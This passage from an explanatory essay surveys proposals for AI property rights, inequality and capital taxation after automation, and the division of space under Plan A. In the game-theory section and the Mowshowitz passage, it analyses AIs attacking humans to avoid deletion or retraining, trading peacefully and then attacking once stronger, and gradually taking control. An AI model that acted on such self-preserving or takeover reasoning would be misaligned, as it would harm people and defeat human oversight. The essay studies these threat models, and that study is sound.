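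This history gives owners only limited reassurance, because princes who kept their palaces still lost their countries. Assadi also discusses the Cherokees, who had treaties with the United States and had taken up modern farming, as Jefferson's government had wished. Andrew Jackson's government sent them to Oklahoma anyway, even though Assadi thinks this hurt Americans by making other tribes stop trusting their offers.

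Alexander thinks property might survive if AI progress is fast, because there would be no time to change the rules, while Assadi's argument requires a slow transition in which AIs come to depend on human law. Assadi puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 5 to 10 per cent, because the supply of chips could not grow fast enough and AIs would have to produce all their own data. He relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which an explosion depends on the returns to research effort, but he calls Davidson's estimates of those returns extremely noisy.

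Assadi's plan would also take some property rights from today's investors. People could still own land, chip factories and AI companies, but they could no longer own the AIs themselves, just as abolition ended property in slaves. An AI company would lose its automatic claim to everything its systems earn. Assadi suggests that it could either train AIs to hand over their wages willingly, which would give it a commercial reason to work on alignment, or keep a stake of less than 100 per cent in each one.

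Filan points out that a company able to train an AI to give away its wages could presumably train it not to rob anyone. Assadi answers that the first AIs may be easy to align but their successors may drift from the first AIs' goals, in which case property law would be a second safeguard. If alignment proved hard from the start, companies would have little reason to build AIs that could keep their earnings, and the plan would work as a kind of pause.

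### Contracts as a way out of war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein also want AIs to hold property, but their argument relies on trade more than on precedent. They describe relations between people and AIs as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. People can attack in ways such as switching an AI off or retraining it to have different goals, while AIs attack by taking away people's ability to pursue their own goals.

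Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner may delete it at any time. An AI with its own goals therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who know this have a reason to attack before it does. Contracts would change the payoffs. The argument depends on how the payoffs compare, and their exact values are illustrative.

| What the two sides do | Under present law | With contracts and long-lasting trade |
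|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Under present law, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

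A promise of peace would not help, because no court could enforce it after one side had wiped out the other. A law against deleting AIs might not help either. It would make AIs better off only by making people worse off, so AIs would have reason to expect people to repeal it. Small contracts avoid both problems. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. A breach would destroy neither side, and the wronged side could sue.

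Salib and Goldstein give each side 3 points for an honest exchange and 1 point if they do not trade. A successful attack earns 5,000 points, but it happens only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001 points, more than it would have gained by attacking. AIs would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged them, and property rights, since otherwise people could take what they earned.

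This result depends on great patience. Salib and Goldstein do not discount later gains, and say that discounting would generally only mean more exchanges were needed. But if there were a 0.1 per cent chance after each exchange that trade would end for some other reason, the expected total would never exceed 3,000 points. On Salib and Goldstein's figures, that chance would have to be below 0.06 per cent for the result to hold. Gains that were larger, or that grew over time, would make this condition easier to meet.

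The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter how long the two sides have traded. In reality, an AI might trade for decades, keep its earnings and attack once it was stronger. Even in the model, contracts do not guarantee peace. If one side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and think granting AIs the rights would help by showing them that people mean to cooperate.

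They cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases the two sides had broadly similar abilities, and each could supply things the other needed.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a superintelligence might hire people even if they have little to offer it. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can pay to hire someone who is worse than you at a job. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Her accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI might pay people to look after its computers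 if the chips it would otherwise use for that work could do something more valuable.

Comparative advantage would give an AI reason to trade with people only if they did not use up whatever the AI was short of. An AI that lacked chips could hire people, who don't need chips to live. An AI that lacked energy would do better to take over the power stations and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark". Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that a person's pay would cover their food. People could still sell land and raw materials, but only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing left to trade.

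They designed it mainly for AIs of "moderate power", which could do great harm but might lose a war. They say an AI that could reliably overpower humanity may need nothing from people, although they think some superintelligences could still benefit from trade. Assadi's argument does not require AIs to need human labour, so it could apply for longer, provided that no single AI or alliance can take over. Contracts might make the years before superintelligence safer even if they could not restrain the AIs that came afterwards.

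### Keeping the title and losing control

Owners could also keep everything they have and still become unimportant. The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares people in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which factories, canals and railways needed in enormous amounts. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force at best, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

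Millidge gives several reasons. The most profitable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and knowing about farms was little help in judging a steel mill. Most of the growth went to new firms, many of which started with a small loan and then reinvested their profits, so outsiders had few chances to buy in. Index funds don't solve this problem for investors today, because they leave out most young companies. Managers also know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and the gap would be much wider if AIs ran it.

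Small losses of share add up. If existing owners got 99 per cent of the new economy in each round of growth and newcomers got the rest, the original owners would be down to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real share going to existing owners is probably below 50 per cent, and at 50 per cent the original owners would have less than 1 per cent after seven rounds. They could still be very rich, with about 78,000 times their original wealth if each round made the economy ten times as large. But they would no longer decide much, and newcomers might outbid them for energy and land.

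This precedent supports part of Alexander's case. In countries that industrialised peacefully, property law survived and many families kept their estates, but they lost the position that the estates had once given them. This history is less worrying for someone who holds AI shares to live comfortably than for someone who hopes to rule a galaxy.

The newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were people, however, and AIs could take their place only if they were able to own and invest. Millidge therefore wants to prevent the rise of independent AIs that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own way, which is almost the opposite of what Assadi recommends. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AIs would find it hard to do business without property, but that if they had it, they would invest better than people and end up with nearly all the capital, even if they never stole anything. He suspects that if people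 lost their wealth too slowly, the AIs would join forces to take the rest, as has often happened to groups with great wealth and little power.

Mowshowitz also lists the assumptions behind forecasts of future shareholder wealth. People have to survive, remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions while dealing with far smarter minds. Governments have to be strong enough to collect taxes, and everyone has to respect private property at any scale, up to whole galaxies. If all of this held, he thinks patient investors would obviously end up with enormous fortunes, but he does not think such a world makes sense.

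*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from markets to governments and culture. Companies and states serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs did the work and fought the wars, and taxes on AI companies funded the state, people would keep their votes but could no longer back them up by going on strike or refusing to serve. Laws could then change step by step in favour of whatever made companies and states more competitive, without any rebellion or theft.

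Other things besides dependence on labour keep a government answerable to its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and Norwegians kept control of the money. Loyal AIs of the kind Alexander hopes for could also warn people that their influence was slipping, but a warning would help only if people could act on it together. Companies and countries that kept people in charge might lose to those that didn't. An international agreement like Plan A would relieve some of this competitive pressure. A slow transition would leave more time to negotiate an agreement, though human influence could also fade further in the meantime.

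Even if people kept control, large shareholders might lose their wealth. Mowshowitz expects that a democracy facing extreme inequality would heavily tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. Most voters would have lost their wages by then, and existing law allows them to raise taxes.

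## If property survives, how unequal would people be?

Voters can tax large fortunes only if property still exists and the state can collect the tax. Suppose both conditions hold, people own the AIs, and AI does all the work. With no wages to earn, people could live only on the return from their capital or on transfers of money from the state, charities or relatives.

Capital is everything besides labour that is used in production, such as factories, data centres and robots. People mostly own it through shares. According to Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, about a third of output has traditionally gone to capital and two thirds to labour. If AI did all the work, all output would go to capital.

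### Two savers over fifty years

When all income comes from capital, a person's wealth grows each year at their rate of return multiplied by the fraction of that return they save. Someone who earns 10 per cent a year and saves 80 per cent of it increases their wealth by 8 per cent a year. If everyone earned and saved at the same rates, nobody's share of the total would change. A person who owned a millionth of the world's wealth would still own a millionth a century later, and a person who owned nothing would still own nothing. Today that person can build wealth by finding a well-paid job and saving, but they couldn't do so in a world without wages.

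Ben also starts with $100,000. The table shows what happens if he saves a little less than Ann or earns a slightly lower return.

| How Ben differs from Ann | Ann after 50 years | Ben after 50 years | Ben's share of their joint wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | $4.7 million | $4.7 million | 50% |
| He earns 9% a year instead of 10% | $4.7 million | $3.2 million | 41% |
| He saves 60% of his earnings instead of 80% | $4.7 million | $1.8 million | 28% |
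| Both | $4.7 million | $1.4 million | 23% |

Ben gets much richer in every case. Even when he saves only 60 per cent, he ends up with 18 times his original wealth, though Ann has two and a half times as much as he does. Higher returns widen the gap faster. If capital earned 100 per cent a year, saving 60 per cent instead of 80 would reduce Ben's share to 28 per cent in eight years and to less than 0.3 per cent in fifty.

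### A frozen society or a widening gap

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the blogger L Rudolf L (2024) expects wealth and power to stay roughly where they are when AI replaces labour. He fears the loss of human ambition, and the version on his own blog is titled "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition". Today it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000 and founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed, yet SpaceX left it far behind. An AI that does research can be copied, however, so anyone who can pay for the chips can have the best one. Poor newcomers would then lose the advantage in talent that sometimes lets them beat the rich.

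In his best case, society resembles a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway, with AI in place of oil. Everyone lives very well, but people matter only because of what they or their relatives did before AGI, such as an uncle's job at OpenAI.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Stanford economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster whom Lermen criticised, think that inequality would keep growing. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to rise from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Most economists think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel agree, but they argue that this correction will stop once machines can work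 without people. Robots would stay useful however many there were, and their owners would eventually receive almost all income.

People would start out very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes, which do not help produce robots. Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, but they are distributed even less equally, with a Gini coefficient probably well over 0.9. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorer half own 1 per cent.

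Trammell and Patel say that income inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95, if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to differ between people, which would push inequality higher.

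Alexander considers returns in his answer to L Rudolf L, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*. He reasons that if everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone should earn about the same return, and shares of wealth should stay roughly fixed. But good advice is little help to small investors who can't buy into young private companies, the problem that Millidge saw with index funds. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. AI could help by pooling small savings or making private companies easier to value, but Trammell and Patel doubt that it would close the gap in returns completely. Even if it did, differences in saving would still make people's wealth diverge, as they did for Ann and Ben.

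Inequality between generations could become just as large. Someone who received $100,000 fifty years after Ann did would own one forty-seventh as much. Today, death and inheritance limit such gaps, and a fortune divided among four children shrinks quickly. If people stopped ageing, the young might never inherit anything and would depend on gifts from relatives. Alexander suspects that in the far future the greatest inequality may be between people who were alive at the beginning and everyone born later.

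Poor countries would also lose their best way of catching up. They have grown quickly by bringing in equipment and methods that make their workers more productive, but this would no longer help once workers are unnecessary. Some have oil or minerals, but natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of them.

### Alexander's figures

These forecasts concern people's shares of wealth, and a small share of a very large economy could still be a fortune. Alexander made this point with a joke about owning a moon, addressed to people who fear joining a "permanent underclass" of those who did not get rich in time. When readers objected to the joke, he restated the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Keeping people without savings as well off as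 they are now would require redistributing 1 per cent of wealth, or 0.0001 per cent if the economy grows a millionfold. He expects charity and government to manage this, since in the United States about 2 per cent of income already goes through charity and 25 per cent through government.

Alexander's arithmetic is right, since 1 per cent of an economy a hundred times as large as today's equals the whole of today's economy, as does a millionth of an economy a million times as large. His comparison with present giving is looser, because it sets a share of wealth against shares of yearly income. Using income for both makes his case slightly stronger. Wages are about two thirds of output today, so after hundredfold growth, two thirds of 1 per cent of each year's output would replace all of today's wages.

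But the jobs might disappear long before the economy had grown a hundredfold. If AI took every job when output had only doubled, replacing the lost wages would take a third of output, on top of the pensions and other benefits that governments already pay. After tenfold growth, it would take about 7 per cent. Alexander concedes that people in the first industries affected may have a very bad time, and that it might last longer than their savings. His investor also has to leave the $25,000 untouched until the growth arrives, but someone who has just lost a job might spend it within a year.

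Alexander's calculation also requires small investors to share in the growth. If the economy grew a hundredfold in ten years, or about 58.5 per cent a year, an investor whose fund earned ten percentage points less each year would have $1.3 million instead of $2.5 million. That investor would fall far behind others but still have a comfortable sum. Being shut out of private companies therefore weakens small investors' hopes of keeping a fixed share more than it weakens Alexander's claim about living standards.

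If output per person rose a hundredfold and all of it went to Americans in proportion to their present shareholdings, the average person in the poorer half would get twice today's average income. But the 42 per cent of Americans who held no shares in 2022 would get nothing without transfers. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an earlier stage, when people still work. In one version, automation raises total consumption and even total wages, yet low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without it. They depend on wages that automation threatens and own too little to benefit from the profits.

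Some things would also stay scarce despite growth. Alexander expects land on Earth and authentic old objects to rise enormously in price, because nobody can make more of them. A person whose income bought the same food and medicine as before might still be unable to afford their old neighbourhood. Whether that person is "as well off as today" depends on how much of their spending goes on things that richer people also want and machines can't supply.

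The worry about AI company employees is easier to answer. Alexander points out that their main advantage is company stock, and anyone can buy shares in Google. He thinks that turning a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one before the singularity would bring little more than pride. He takes the danger of rule by a few oligarchs seriously, but considers it a threat to democracy and freedom, which founding another software company would not prevent.

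### Taxing capital

At least on paper, a fairly ordinary tax could make wealth more equal over time instead of less. Suppose everyone earns a 10 per cent return and saves 80 per cent of their income, as Ann does, and the state takes a quarter of all returns and pays the money out equally. Average wealth still grows by 8 per cent a year, but the gap between any person's wealth and the average grows by only 6 per cent. After fifty years, someone who started with nothing would have 61 per cent of the average, and someone who started with ten times the average would have four and a half times. Someone who started with nothing and spent every payment would never own anything but would always have a quarter of the average income. Alexander argues more generally that taxes high enough to push the return on wealth below the growth rate of the economy would eventually make everyone equal, and he thinks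 it quite likely that voters would choose them.

This example assumes that the tax changes neither how much people save nor where they invest. Trammell and Patel recommend taxing capital but doubt both assumptions. They want the tax to rise with wealth, because a flat tax would not offset the advantage of rich people who save more and earn higher returns. They admit that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because in an automated economy growth comes mainly from saving.

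They also want the tax to be global. Robot factories that need no local workers could be built anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space. Owners could leave their existing machines in place and put all their new investment in a country with lower taxes, which would soon have most of the capital. Trammell and Patel estimate that at a 5 per cent return, a low-tax country would take about a decade to have twice as much capital as a country that started with the same amount. At a 100 per cent return, it would take a year at most. A tax haven could then outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Land cannot be moved, but a tax on natural resources can raise no more than those resources earn, which would be too little to contain inequality for a long time.

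The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's share of income may never fall to zero. For capital to outgrow wages without limit, each new machine has to earn enough to cover its loss in value and persuade someone to save, no matter how many machines there already are. AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value a year because better models replace it, and savers might want another 3 per cent, so the return would have to stay above 33 per cent for ever. If it ever fell below that, accumulation would stop, and capital might end up with 70 or 80 per cent of income instead of all of it.

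Albrecht also argues that as long as people still earn wages, a tax on capital would hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on earning 5 per cent after tax. If the state takes half, investments have to earn 10 per cent before tax, so people build fewer machines and each worker produces less. A global tax would stop capital moving abroad, but people could still spend their money instead of investing it. If savers were this inflexible, giving workers all the revenue would not quite make up for the lost output in the long run.

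This is a good reason for caution during the transition, but it matters much less in a world where AI does all the work and nobody has a wage to lose. A person without capital there gets nothing unless somebody pays a transfer, so a tax that funds one can leave that person far better off even if it slows growth. It would still be a mistake to adopt a tax designed for that world while most people live on wages.

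One alternative is a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally. Trammell and Patel accept that in a fully automated economy this would not discourage saving. It would give everyone an income but allow ownership to become ever more concentrated, so it suits people who care only about living standards better than those who fear the power that comes with wealth. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that once autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources, human consumption may be too small a part of the economy for a tax on it to raise enough revenue. They compare taxing such systems to harvesting, where taking less now leaves more to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value the future. For the years before AI systems reach that stage, their summary *The future of tax policy* recommends taxing services that people consume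 differently from investment in productive capital.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a tax on each unit of AI output, though it looks simpler, would help only for a short time. In its model, hardware is the scarce input, so the share of income that goes to AI software eventually falls towards zero, leaving less and less to tax.

### Who would go on paying?

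After a hundredfold boom, the sums needed would be so small that a few generous people could provide them. L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled sixteen times, from a little over $6 trillion, 1 per cent of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth $500,000. Alexander notes that many people getting rich from AI have expressed interest in giving. But recipients could not enforce a promise to give, and donors who lived for centuries might change their minds.

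L Rudolf L worries mainly about power, and his argument resembles that of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks that once states no longer needed people as workers or soldiers, people would have to rely on benevolence, and competition would favour states that spent less on people and more on AI. Democratic institutions might preserve that benevolence, but he estimates that only about 13 per cent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. Governments would also find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners.

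He adds that, according to the book *The Great Leveler*, large reductions in inequality have always followed total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. That is a reason to doubt that voters would equalize fortunes, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would support the poor. Germany and Britain introduced state pensions in peacetime while great fortunes survived. Supporting everyone would also cost the rich far less after hundredfold growth than those pensions cost taxpayers at the time.

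Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because the state would no longer have to reward hard work and because people see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. They also suggest that ordinary people might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, even if nobody needed their labour. In a comment under their essay, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. If the threat did work, he adds, the state would have a reason to keep fewer free people around. His objection is convincing, because a government that feared its citizens in this way would probably watch and restrict them more closely, and it could do so with the same AIs that had replaced their labour.

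The form of a transfer affects how easily it could disappear. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares giving everyone capital with taxing capital to pay a basic income. In its model, the two can produce the same distribution of after-tax income, but only if the basic income rises with total income from capital. A fixed payment that started at half of average income would be worth about 1 per cent of it after fifty years of growth at 8 per cent. Owners who wanted to pay less would only have to stop the payment from rising. Plan A's citizen's dividend is tied to computing power, which would prevent this as long as the rule lasted. A basic income would also be more exposed to tax evasion than a grant of capital.

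If property is as secure as this discussion assumes, people who owned shares could keep their income without a new vote every year. But they could also sell the shares and spend the money, and without wages they would have almost no chance of earning it back. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people may spend their capital.

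## How would space be divided and the rules enforced?

A state can give its citizens shares only in things that people may own. Lawyers already disagree about whether anyone may own an asteroid, and diplomats wrote space law without considering galaxies.

### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids "national appropriation" of space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, occupation or any other means. It also makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. The treaty does not mention private ownership of land, and lawyers still disagree about whether it allows such ownership.

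Some think a company may claim anything the Outer Space Treaty does not expressly forbid it to claim. The more common view is that a claim to land means little unless a state recognises and defends it, and that a state defending a private claim to part of the Moon would be appropriating it through its citizens. After NASA landed a spacecraft on the asteroid Eros in 2001, Gregory Nemitz, who had registered a claim to the asteroid, billed the agency $20 for parking. He took his claim to an American court and lost.

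The law is more permissive about extracting material than about claiming territory. In 2015 the US Congress gave Americans the right to own and sell what they extract from asteroids, while stating that the United States claimed no sovereignty over them. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but fishers own their catch. The comparison works for a few tonnes of metal but fails for Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, in which robots use up the whole of Mercury in 31 years. A company that did this would leave none of the planet for anyone else, even though it had never owned it. The stricter Moon Agreement of 1979 bars private ownership of land anywhere in the solar system beyond Earth, but no major space power has ratified it.

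*Space Citizen*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, traces the gaps in the rules to the twentieth century, when states were the main actors in space. *Influencing United Nations Space Governance* calls the UN's rules on permanent settlement and space resources vague. Clearer rules could do harm if they came too soon. In *Space governance*, Moorhouse (2022) lists distributing resources fairly and avoiding premature lock-in among the areas that need work. A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice. So far no country has had much to gain by leaving, because nobody can yet take anything of great value from space, but superintelligence could change that within a few years.

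### Equal shares that people can sell

Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe a more definite arrangement in the Epilogue and the Space Governance Supplement of Plan A. AI Futures Project recommends Plan A as a whole, but the Epilogue is more tentative. A co-author says that by this stage people should mostly leave such questions to superintelligences, and that the team sketched one possible answer to make the idea concrete. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects a lot of bargaining beforehand. Countries, companies or individuals would choose the values of their own AIs, and the AIs would settle conflicts between those values through deals too complicated for people to follow.

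According to readers who have discussed it, the Epilogue gives everyone a claim to the same fraction of the reachable universe, which they may sell. In a comment on the forum essay *In Defense of ASI Socialism*, Denkenberger very roughly estimates each person's share as one galaxy, one star in the Milky Way and an Earth-sized piece of the Dyson swarm. With 8.2 billion people, an equal share of the Sun's output would be about a quarter of the sunlight that now falls on the Earth, or more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses. Each person would also get about 30 stars and, on Ord's count, 2.4 galaxies.

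These assets would become useful at different times. Robots might finish the swarm within decades, but a probe would typically need thousands of years to reach the star and millions to reach even a nearby large galaxy. Denkenberger therefore suggests letting people sell the three assets separately. Someone who wanted a comfortable life near the Sun could keep the sunlight and sell the galaxy to a buyer who cared about the distant future.

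One participant in the dispute over owning galaxies guesses that an average galaxy would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market in early 2026. The higher figure comes from dividing the world's total assets, about $500 trillion, by 20 billion galaxies. The lower figure is based on the risk that, if all the galaxies together sold for less than about 1 per cent of those assets, whoever held power a thousand years later might declare the auction unfair and cancel the sales.

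At the higher price, 2.4 galaxies would bring in about $60,000, the same as the average person's wealth today. The figures match because buyers would be trading all the wealth on Earth for all the galaxies. For this reason, another reader doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even among people who care little about their galaxies. But buyers need only pay what sellers will accept, and someone who expects nothing from a place 2.5 million light years away might sell it for very little.

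To guard against hasty sales, the Supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell, which it describes as somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing the universe in stages, with 10 per cent of resources now, another 10 per cent in a century, another in a millennium and so on. Later generations would then get something, and people could correct mistakes between rounds. But if each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the tenth round would come after 10 billion years, when most of the galaxies would already be out of reach. The later rounds would have to come sooner, or probes would have to secure the territory before anyone owned it.

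The Epilogue also sets aside 10 per cent of resources for people who behaved altruistically. The Supplement explains the worry behind such rules, which is that if people expect the future to go to whoever has the most bargaining power, they will spend the intelligence explosion manoeuvring for position instead of cooperating to reduce its dangers. A reward for altruism gives them a different motive, but somebody has to judge who deserves it. Once people know they could win galaxies, a large donation in 2029 is weaker evidence of the donor's character than the same donation in 2019.

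### Does owning less mean dying sooner?

A critic of the Epilogue, writing in July 2026, objects that letting everyone sell would let the rich buy, turning wealth from before AGI into permanent control of the universe. The critic expects Plan A to go better than at least 95 per cent of the futures humanity might get and would count people lucky to live in it, but thinks it wrong to present a permanent underclass as tolerable in a published plan. Policymakers might forget the condition that everyone in this underclass would be rich by today's standards.

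The critic's main argument is that unequal shares of space would lead to unequal lifespans. Unequal luxury matters less as everyone gets richer, because people soon tire of extra rooms in a mansion. But a mind running on a computer needs usable energy for every year it experiences, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much energy as one. The critic concludes that someone with one galaxy could live only about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in one decade. The critic compares people with smaller shares to poor people in rich countries, who no longer die in famines but still die of treatable illness.

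The conclusion holds only for people who have almost eliminated every other cause of death. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. All the light that one galaxy's stars will ever give off, if collected and stored, would power such a mind for about 10⁴⁶ years. A person with a one-in-a-billion chance of dying each year would live a billion years on average and use hardly any of that energy. Energy would become scarce only for minds that ran extremely fast, grew enormously or copied themselves vast numbers of times. Such minds may exist one day, and the gap between their owners could then be as large as the critic fears.

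Distance weakens the argument further for owners who stay on Earth. The critic suggests that an owner with no other use for a galaxy could mine it and send the output back to Earth. By Ord's figures, nothing sent back from about 18 billion of the 20 billion galaxies would ever arrive. Owning one of those galaxies could lengthen the life of a copy or descendant who lived there, but not the life of an owner on Earth.

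The critic's first remedy is to ban people from selling their shares, using them as collateral or leasing them for a thousand years. Similar bans already exist. Most countries forbid people to sell their organs, no country lets them sell themselves into slavery, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. Allowing free sale has had worse results. When Russia privatised its industry in the 1990s, the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

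A ban could leave people with galaxies that they cannot afford to settle, but Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates suggest that it need not. In the antimatter version of their plan, the whole swarm would need 2.3 hours to collect the energy for launches to 4.1 billion galaxies, so one person's share of the swarm could power the launch to one galaxy in less than five hours. The machines would also cost something, but an owner who kept some sunlight would not have to give up half a galaxy to pay for the journey to it.

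The second remedy is to divide only the region within 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process. The first region contains perhaps ten million stars, or one for every 800 people, and Andromeda would be divided in about the 2,500th round. At one round a year, the division would reach Ord's limit after 16.5 million years, by which time only about 0.3 per cent of the galaxies would have moved out of reach. Waiting this long would lose little, provided everyone obeyed the rules in the meantime.

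A reader pointed out that people could claim more in later rounds by cloning themselves, or by having many children and secretly shaping them to share their parents' aims. The reader would count all clones as one claimant and treat forced shaping of children as a violation of their rights. Counting clones as one claimant would be hard if they had lived apart for centuries and become different people. Giving out equal shares on a fixed date would avoid the race to multiply, but people born after that date would get no share.

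### Who should be allowed a galaxy?

Even equal owners might do terrible things with their property, so the Epilogue forbids slavery and torture everywhere. The Supplement says that superintelligences may have to think hard about what counts as torture, since that depends on which experiences are bad for the being that has them. This is harder to judge for digital minds, which might suffer without showing it in any way people would recognise.

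One reader of Plan A thinks such rules are far too weak. Many people are religious fundamentalists or are just as fanatical about a secular creed, and this reader sees no reason to give them large parts of the universe. They might obey every rule about torture and still waste nearly all the value their regions could have contained.

Others defended the equal division as a peace treaty. People once fought wars over religion, and each side sincerely believed that the other side winning would be horrible. An agreement to live and let live turned out better than most of the alternatives. They argued that if the fanatics got nothing, every group would have to fight for control of the future, and the best one might not win. One defender also expected dogmas to soften over the billions of years settlers would have, since few beliefs survive unchanged for even a few thousand.

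AI might prevent that softening. A believer could tell an obedient AI to keep them faithful, and it might be very good at doing so. The sceptics think only a few people would be both that strictly orthodox and farsighted enough to fix their beliefs for ever. Their opponent answers that foresight isn't necessary, because once one member of a congregation has made the commitment, the others may have to follow to prove their own loyalty. The history of religious change is a poor guide here because it comes from societies in which parents could not guarantee what their children would believe. A possible rule would forbid anyone to make a permanent commitment without understanding what they were giving up.

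Some participants would rather use "coherent extrapolated volition", a procedure Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, than divide the universe among people's present values. Like Bostrom's 2003 suggestion, it would have a superintelligence work out what people would want after much more thought. A common objection is that someone who had thought for a thousand years might want things that look alien to the person who started. One participant would therefore ask the wiser versions of a person only how to help the present one, and act only where many simulated versions agreed. Equal shares can be explained in a sentence, but the same participant concedes that nobody has yet explained this approach in a paragraph that an ordinary reader would find obviously fair.

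A right to leave would protect people born in a fanatic's galaxy only if they could use it. The owner might stop their ship from leaving, and a refugee from Andromeda would need 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way. A force inside the fanatic's galaxy would have to protect that right.

### War and suffering among the stars

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Dark Skies* (2020), argues that settling space would make humanity less safe. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, a danger that Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro had raised in the 1990s. Colonies on other worlds would have their own interests, and their people might eventually become separate species. Deudney also fears that a power that controlled the space around the Earth could rule everyone on it. He would put off large-scale settlement and use space for protecting the Earth and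 for arms control.

Émile P. Torres extended the argument to other stars in "Space colonization and suffering risks" (2018). Torres argued that settlers there would come to differ in their bodies, minds, religions and politics until they could hardly understand or trust one another. No central government could police them, because its orders would take years or millennia to arrive. Threats of retaliation would also fail to keep the peace if victims could not tell who had attacked them. Each civilisation would then have reason to strike before its neighbours did. Torres concluded that people should delay settlement for as long as possible.

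Deudney's warning applies best to the solar system, where an asteroid could reach the Earth within years and neighbours would have many reasons to fight. Between stars, the wars Torres describes depend on attackers having the advantage. They might not, since an invader has to carry weapons across light years, while the defender can draw energy from a whole star. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a universe in which defence is easier, so the inhabitants of most stars and galaxies can govern themselves without much fear of conquest. It finds that some of the worst dangers remain, and that strong defences make one of them harder to deal with. If a cruel government created suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming, its neighbours might be unable to invade and stop it.

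Punishment for conquering a distant galaxy would come too late. If someone conquered an occupied galaxy as far away as Andromeda, the news would take 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way and a fleet sent in response would take slightly longer to arrive, so the conquerors would have had more than five million years to prepare. The inhabitants of the nearest galaxies might also prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the fighting to others.

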